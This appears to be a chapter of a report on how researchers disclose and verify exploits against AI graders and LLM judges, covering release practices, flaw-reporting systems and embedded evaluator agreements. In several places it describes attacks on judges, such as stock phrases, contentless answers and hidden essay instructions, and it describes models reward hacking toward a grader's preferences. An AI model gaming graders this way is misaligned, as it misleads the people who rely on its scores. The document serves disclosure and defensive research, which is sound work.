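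Before submitting the paper, the team contacted the developers of all 13 defenses and offered them code or adversarial examples to check the results. The developers of 12 defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the other defense never replied to the first message. Their acknowledgment is strong evidence that the weaknesses exist, because they had every reason to dispute the results. It is weaker evidence of how large the weaknesses are, since someone can accept that an attack works without repeating the full measurement.

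Tramèr and colleagues then released the code for all their attacks, so we can't tell from their paper how far readers would have trusted the acknowledgments alone. Their example does show that researchers can both contact the owner and publish the code.

The paper also gives a reason to doubt that the working exploit is the most important thing to publish. Earlier attack papers had usually shown only the final, successful attack, not how the researchers found it. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that this partly explains the weak tests, because many authors had tested their own defense by reusing an attack on an earlier one without adapting it. No single strategy would have broken all 13 defenses. The search procedure can therefore matter more than the exploit for a claim about scope, as it did when the null model's creators turned to Llama judges.

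### What researchers release, and what they explain

Many researchers withhold material without saying why. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* sampled 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 and classed 36% of them, about 29, as functionally closed-source. Some of these papers did link to code, but the links were broken or led to empty repositories, so a reader who checks only for a link would overestimate how much others can test.

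The survey recommends releasing code that demonstrates an attack where appropriate, and otherwise explaining in the paper why it was withheld. It also raises the question of whether researchers who withhold the code should still publish the finding. For attacks on graders, they often should, because a warning is useful to people who rely on the scores even if they can't rerun the attack.

Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, looked at 54 papers that introduced AI agents for breaking into computer systems.

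| What the paper did | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Released the code | 21 | 39% |
| Printed the attack prompts but released no code | 6 | 11% |
| Withheld or restricted the material for a stated security reason | 4 | 7% |
| Said nothing about availability | 23 | 43% |

Of the 27 papers that released neither code nor prompts, only four gave security as the reason. The other 23 may have omitted them for commercial reasons, because the code was unfinished, or for no reason at all. Missing code is therefore not reliable evidence of caution.

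Of the papers that released material, 70% mentioned that people could misuse the work, compared with 44% of the rest. Some kind of countermeasure, such as general advice to defenders, was reported in 41% of the papers that released material and 26% of the rest, even though withholding material for a stated security reason counted as a countermeasure. The sample is too small to explain the difference, but it suggests that closed papers were no more careful than open ones.

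Happe and Cito also compared the 2026 ethics rules of six security conferences. The rules cover topics including harms, mitigations and notifying vendors, and all six conferences can reject papers that ignore them. None of the seven requirements they identified obliges authors who withhold material to explain how others could check the result. Conferences may cover this elsewhere, but it would fit beside the question of harm, because withholding material affects both the harm a paper could do and how well others can check it.

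Neither survey covers graders specifically, and both record only what the papers report.

### Substitutes for full release

Researchers who withhold an exploit can still give readers some reason to trust the finding. The four main substitutes support different claims.

| Substitute | Existence | Size | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation by the owner | Strong, especially if the owner had reason to deny it | Good if the owner repeats the measurement | Covers only the owner's system |
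| Restricted archive | Strong if an outsider runs the exploit | Strong if an outsider rescores the trials | Good if outsiders may test other systems |
| Cryptographic commitment | None by itself | Shows that the data hasn't changed since | None |
| Anonymized results | Weak | Lets readers check the arithmetic | Shows variation, but among unnamed systems |

### Confirmation by the owner

Telling the system's owner before publishing is often the easiest substitute for releasing a working exploit, but few researchers seem to do it. None of the 80 papers in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* said that its authors had done so. Nine of the papers in Happe and Cito's sample described getting around a model's safety controls, and none said that the authors had reported this to the model's developer.

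An owner's confirmation of a flaw is more convincing when it embarrasses the owner than when the owner gains from announcing it. When owners help write the paper, as Chatbot Arena's operators did with Huang and colleagues, the researchers get better data but the confirmation is less independent.

A repair is better evidence than a statement because it takes the owner some work. When Anthropic described the software flaws found by its Claude Mythos Preview model, over 99% had no patch, so it withheld their details. Readers had to take most of the claim on trust. In a headline, Tom's Hardware called it a sales pitch and objected that claims of thousands of severe flaws relied on only 198 manual reviews.

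A random sample of 198 reports would be enough to estimate the share of genuine flaws to within about seven percentage points. But while the reports stay private, outsiders can't verify that the reviewed ones were chosen at random.

Anthropic's public dashboard of the flaws it has disclosed lists 629 as patched. It also lists 733 official identifiers, though one flaw can have two. This is good evidence that the model found hundreds of real flaws. It doesn't establish the full total, because the company discloses a flaw only after people have reviewed it. A patch also doesn't show that a flaw was severe. In an analysis cited by Tom's Hardware, Red Hat found that many of the bugs posed no security concern.

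Graders have no official identifiers, but an owner can do something similar by releasing a corrected version or withdrawing scores. An owner's statement that the problem is fixed deserves more caution. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* reports that another exploit succeeded at 92 of the 524 points in the defenders' work where the original exploit had stopped working. Some of those points were unfinished repairs, but the result shows why an owner should test for more than the exploit it received. Withholding the exploit also prevents outsiders from testing the repair.

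### Restricted archives

In 2013 David Relman, a microbiologist who wrote an editorial about the botulinum discovery, complained that scientists could only publish everything or have the government classify it. In 2025 the journal Science tried something in between with a biosecurity study led by Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. The journal rejected the first version because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. It later accepted a version with different levels of access, a first for the journal. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, helps run the system.

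The rejection is direct evidence that withholding an exploit can make a finding less credible to reviewers, and the later acceptance suggests that a working system for controlled access can restore that credibility. An independent organization is better suited to controlling access than the researchers, who may not want a rival to find their mistakes. Keim recommended a neutral third party for this reason, or a fixed date for making the material public.

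In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) divides the material from a study of weaknesses in language models into two sets. Anyone can see the test protocol, scoring rules, summary results and redacted prompts. Only peer reviewers and the affected companies can get the full transcripts, and Schwarz says access beyond those groups "is not automatically granted or advertised."

The public set gives readers some help in judging the size of the effect by explaining that each test used 50 or 100 trials per model, and the paper reports a range of uncertainty for each rate. The paper also lists 41 "risk patterns" but marks some as purely theoretical, which keeps readers from overestimating the number of confirmed weaknesses. Readers still can't check whether Schwarz scored a particular answer correctly. Reviewers can do so by opening the archive, but reviews are usually confidential, so readers rarely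 learn whether anyone did.

Reviewers don't have to check everything. If a share *e* of the trials has the wrong score, and a reviewer rescores *k* of them chosen at random from a large archive, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*

If 10% of the scores are wrong, rescoring 22 trials gives about a 90% chance of finding an error. This works only if the reviewer picks the trials. A short public note on what the reviewer ran and found would let readers benefit too.

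How much an archive helps to establish a finding's scope depends on who is allowed to use it. Peer reviewers and one affected company are unlikely to test ten other judges, so the operators of those judges need access too. The archive also has to exist. When their paper came out, Li and colleagues had only promised controlled access to their attack sequences, much as the journal's editors had only expected sharing in 2013.

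### Cryptographic commitments

A cryptographic commitment works like a fingerprint of a file. The researcher runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the string or find another file with the same one. The researcher publishes

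*c* = *H*(*r* + *m*)

where *H* is the hash function, *m* is the withheld file, *r* is a long random number and the plus sign means joining the two together. Later the researcher reveals *m* and *r*, perhaps only to an auditor, who repeats the calculation. If the result matches *c*, the file is the one that existed when the researcher published the string.

The random number *r* is especially important for attacks on graders because some exploits, such as Zhao and colleagues' contentless answers, are short enough to guess. Without *r*, anyone could hash a list of guesses and, if one matched, confirm the text the researcher was trying to withhold.

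A commitment can't show that an exploit works, because the fingerprint of a useless file looks like that of a real exploit. It mainly strengthens an archive, by showing that the researchers didn't alter the data after someone asked to see it. They could still have left out failed trials before making the fingerprint. Committing to the test questions and scoring rules before running the trials would guard against some of that.

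It also matters who receives the fingerprint. Schwarz says that one "can be provided" to reviewers and affected companies, which doesn't help other readers. Anthropic's dashboard publishes its fingerprints in a ledger, which is better partly because it makes selective disclosure easier to notice. Someone could commit to 100 guesses and later reveal only the few that were right, but readers of a public ledger could see the entries that were never revealed.

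### Anonymized results

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* withholds its exploits because some of the flaws had no patch. It includes the outcome of each task, with labels replacing the program names and types of flaw, and the scripts that turn the outcomes into the paper's tables. The paper acknowledges that outsiders can recompute the tables but can't rerun the tasks.

Recomputing can catch real mistakes, but only in the arithmetic. For example, the study excluded 34 of its 288 records on the unpublished flaws. The researchers say they did this without regard to the scores, but outsiders can't confirm this because the logs are private.

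The labels also make it hard to judge where the results apply. AI agents scored higher at repair than at attack in two of the five unpublished environments, and lower in the other three. A company can see that the balance varies, but not which result applies to software like its own. Similarly, a table of unnamed LLM judges could show that some are nearly immune to attack and others very vulnerable, but readers wouldn't know which ones to stop using.

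The study partly makes up for this with a similar comparison on 209 flaws that were already public. Other researchers can examine those flaws and use them to judge the general approach. Good results on the public flaws would not confirm the hidden results, because the hidden tasks may differ in difficulty. A team that attacks graders could similarly publish its full exploit against a retired judge and withhold the one for a judge still in use, provided the published exploit doesn't also work on the current judge.

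The researchers also withhold the solutions to keep them away from future models, a reason unrelated to misuse. Withholding can therefore make later results more credible but the present one harder to check, so they offer other researchers controlled access to reproduce the work. The concern about future models applies more to test answers than to exploits, because an exploit loses most of its value once the owner repairs the grader, while a leaked answer stays useful as long as the question is in the test.

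## Who should receive a report about a broken grader

A team that withholds an exploit but wants it confirmed has to decide who gets a copy. For a flaw in a web browser, the obvious choice is its maker. A flaw in an LLM judge may concern the company that trained the model, the benchmark team that wrote the judge's instructions and every laboratory that downloaded the judge, and these groups often have no contact with one another.

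### A standard report and a center to pass it on

Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarize the main proposal for this problem, from a paper with 34 authors. They observe that many researchers who find flaws in AI systems don't report them, or tell only one developer when several developers' systems have the same flaw. In a talk on the same proposal, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre adds that companies' own testers can't cover everything that might go wrong.

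The proposal has four parts: a standard report form, rules for testers that come with legal protection, a reporting program at each company, and a center that passes reports to everyone affected. It deals with AI systems in general, so the table below applies the form to an invented weakness in an LLM judge.

| What the report contains | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The system | The judge model and version, its instructions, and how the software reads its verdict |
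| Timestamps | The dates of the tests |
| A description of the flaw | A stock phrase makes the judge accept wrong answers |
| Steps to reproduce it | The phrase and the test questions |
| How often it happens | The judge accepts 62 of 100 wrong answers with the phrase and 5 without it |
| Policies it violates | Possibly none |
| Tags for setting priorities | High severity, probably shared with other models |

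The entry on how to reproduce the flaw makes the report a working exploit, and any copy could leak. The policy entry is awkward because companies' policies mostly concern harmful uses and outputs, and a judge that accepts a wrong answer may not break any of them.

A detailed entry for the system would be especially useful. It might have explained why Zhao and colleagues and Li and colleagues got conflicting results for the same judges.

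The rules for testers, which Longpre and Appel call rules of engagement, define what a researcher may do to a company's system. In return, the company offers a "safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the rules. Researchers need this protection because terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automatic data collection, and submitting thousands of test answers to an automated judge could fall under such a ban. Perelman faced a similar obstacle in ETS's terms for classroom use.

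Each company would also run a reporting program that let researchers stay anonymous and keep in touch while the company reproduced and repaired the flaw. Longpre and Appel note that many companies offer only an e-mail address.

The center would send each report to the developers, hosting sites, app makers and government agencies that need it, and to the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of the delay and handle requests for more time.

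### A weakness shared by four companies and 40 benchmarks

Suppose the phrase in the table works on judges from four AI companies, and 40 benchmarks use one of those judges. Without a center, the researcher has to find 44 contacts and persuade each that the problem is real. A center would take a single report from the researcher, notify the companies and benchmark teams, and set a publication date, perhaps 90 days away, as Project Zero does for software.

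The benchmark teams could probably act first because they control the judge's instructions. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the question from the prompt made a similar attack much less effective. The companies could train later models to reject the phrase. The researcher would publish on the agreed date.

The center would first have to find the 40 benchmarks. Longpre and Appel acknowledge that it is hard to list everyone who builds on a model, because companies often do so without telling the public. Published benchmarks usually name their judge, so a literature search would find many of them, but it would miss a school's grading product or a private training run.

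Each extra recipient also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% for the four companies and 36% for all 44 recipients. The real risk depends on who the recipients are and how long they must keep the report secret. The PHP embargo, which covered close to 100 vendors, failed shortly before its planned end.

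The four companies may also compete on the 40 benchmarks, which creates a problem that software security rarely faces. A browser maker gains nothing from a hole in its own browser, but a company that learns how to fool its own judge could use the trick to raise its models' scores. Even an honest company might accidentally let the report into its training data. The center could reduce this risk by giving the exploit to the benchmark teams first and telling the companies only the general class of attack until those teams had changed their prompts. That order makes sense when a new prompt fixes most of the problem. It would have been less suitable for Zheng and colleagues' null model, which beat both defenses they tried, because only the company that made the judge could have repaired the judge itself.

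Some teams would probably not have finished their repairs by the publication date. Benchmark teams often keep an old version of a judge so that new scores remain comparable with earlier ones, and a repair to the company's latest model doesn't fix the old version. Other benchmarks no longer have an active maintainer. The center couldn't force repairs in either case, but it could publish a list of the unrepaired benchmarks so that readers would know which scores to doubt.

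### What exists in 2026

Some of the researchers behind the proposal have since built part of it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. The reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only two forms asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, although recipients said this was critical for deciding what to handle first.

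The survey found some coordination between organizations in eight of the 12 systems, including channels run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But it found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness. A researcher who tells one company about a shared flaw therefore shouldn't assume that the others will hear of it.

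FLARE-AI, the team's own system, replaces the separate forms with one form with six required questions. It suggests recipients based on the model named in the report, and the reporter chooses which to include. The reporter can also download the report and send it directly.

FLARE-AI could probably send a report of the invented judge weakness to all four companies and CERT/CC in one step. But its recipients are developers, security agencies, flaw databases and coordinators, so the researcher might still have to contact the 40 benchmark teams separately. FLARE-AI also keeps no central store of reports, partly because a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. It delivers reports but doesn't do the rest of the center's job, such as setting a publication date and following up with recipients who don't respond. CERT/CC has long done that work for software, and two of the paper's authors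 are based there, so it may be the best existing organization to ask.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, said in August 2026 that there is no central place to report reward hacking. A developer that wants to know whether others have seen its model's latest reward hack would need a shared record, which FLARE-AI doesn't provide.

It is too early to know whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates to future research. Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their feedback improved it.

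### Bounties and legal protection

A bug bounty might encourage people to report a broken grader, but the companies' programs are poorly suited to such reports. Longpre and Appel say that developers often limit AI bounties to security flaws, and they want companies to widen the scope. The *FLARE-AI* survey lists what several reporting channels cover, and not all of these channels pay.

| Channel | Whose systems | What it accepts |
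|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Its own | Vulnerabilities |
| Google's AI program | Its own | Vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Its own | Vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI's content reports | Its own | Safety incidents |
| CERT/CC | Anyone's | Vulnerabilities |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Anyone's | Vulnerabilities, hazards and some incidents |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone's | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents |

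It is unclear whether a judge that accepts a stock phrase has a "vulnerability" in this sense. Longpre and colleagues define the term broadly, as conditions that may lead to harm, loss or a broken policy, and an undeserved grade could count as harm. A company's security team could reasonably answer that nobody's account or data is at risk. These distinctions can be fine. Google's program, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts only three. A report about a hidden instruction in a student's essay probably has a better chance of acceptance than one about a reward model's bias toward long answers, because it is closer to what security teams already handle.

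Mozilla's 0DIN, a bounty program for generative AI, looks better suited to a shared weakness because it takes reports about any company's systems. Benchmark teams generally have less money to offer, and many don't invite reports, as Chen and colleagues found for medical benchmarks.

A bounty for reporting a flaw in a grader may also be worth less than exploiting the flaw. A few thousand dollars might satisfy a student or an academic, but a company could earn far more from a high place on a leaderboard. So a bounty is more likely to bring in reports from people who had no plans to cheat.

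Legal protection has similar gaps. A safe harbor binds only the company that offers it, so someone testing judges from four companies needs four promises, and perhaps another from the benchmark's operator. Longpre and colleagues still described such protection as essential in 2026 and warned that a better reporting system doesn't settle researchers' liability. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by testing a judge they have downloaded, but the results won't always apply to a closed one.

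### Conferences that want both code and caution

Researchers who submit an attack to a conference also have to follow its rules, which can conflict. In 2025, USENIX Security, a leading security conference, began expecting authors to share their code and data or justify withholding them. It also requires authors to discuss the ethics of their work. NeurIPS authors fill out a checklist with separate questions about whether they provide their code and whether they have safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. They may answer no to the first if they give a reason.

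ICML asks for a statement about a paper's wider effects. In 2026, Longpre and colleagues used their statement to warn that attackers might target a central collection of flaws.

Printing a working exploit in an attack paper satisfies the preference for openness but may do avoidable harm. The rules allow justified exemptions for papers that withhold the exploit, but an exemption doesn't give readers another way to check the result. Many conferences already have volunteers who test authors' code. They could run the exploit privately and add a sentence to the paper saying what they confirmed.

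Conference peer review usually takes several months, so a team that warns the affected companies and benchmark maintainers when it submits its paper can give them reasonable time to make repairs without delaying publication. This works only if the team doesn't post the full paper online in the meantime.

### Graders inside AI companies

AI companies keep many of the most important graders private, such as the reward models and safety tests they use during training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed how models can increasingly favor a grader's preferences over a user's instructions as training progresses. A flaw in such a grader could therefore shape a model that millions of people use. Outsiders can study these graders only with the company's permission, under a contract that determines how much the public learns.

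Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to such contracts in the fall of 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic argued that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors, so outsiders should examine that information and report their conclusions. OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in November. The terms for two of them, Apollo Research and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, are public in some detail.

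| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Six people with employee-like access | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected safety tests |
| **Redactions** | Anthropic may remove non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
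| **What the assessor may say about limits** | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require redactions of "certain sensitive findings", according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The first major test suggests that this power is broader than it sounds. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, METR freely shared its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative for those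 conclusions.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR responded by including a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers could see where the argument had gaps, which is much better than hiding the redactions, but they had to trust METR about the missing evidence. The assessment concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so it doesn't show how the company would treat a report about a broken grader. Such a report might well need fewer redactions, because METR could describe the general type of flaw and its measured effect without revealing how the company trains its models.

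Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the project closest to an audit of graders. Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public report would have to omit a test failure that occurred only on such a model. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company would still learn of the failure. Transluce can also take disputes about redactions to that committee, and it accepts no payment from OpenAI for the work.

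Apollo Research faces a different restriction. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's announcement, which says that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a reward model gives high scores to empty answers. If OpenAI declined to attest to this, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions. Apollo could also test the claim in minutes, but only if OpenAI gave it access to the reward model.

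The engineer might also find it hard to raise the matter. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the four organizations can read the company's internal messages, and that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The restriction is serious for grader flaws because the people who run a training job are likely to be the first to notice that a model is getting undeserved scores.

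OpenAI's terms also allow for delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix problems before findings are published. Under the arrangements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can also ask assessors to publish later. A delay is sensible while a grader is still in use, as long as the delay has a fixed end. Project Zero's early experience with software vendors shows the risk of letting the owner of a flaw choose the publication date.

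OpenAI's other two assessors show how much the intended reader can vary. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests may have missed, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers to help them make improvements, though it also plans to publish some findings. Reporting to the researchers may be the quickest way to get a grader fixed, but it doesn't tell outsiders that earlier safety scores were wrong.

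Companies can also report such problems themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process for disclosing unexpected or concerning behavior by its models, and came with six reports from the previous six months. Such a report could describe a model exploiting a broken grader. Because the process is voluntary, outsiders can't conclude that the company's graders are sound just because it hasn't reported a problem.
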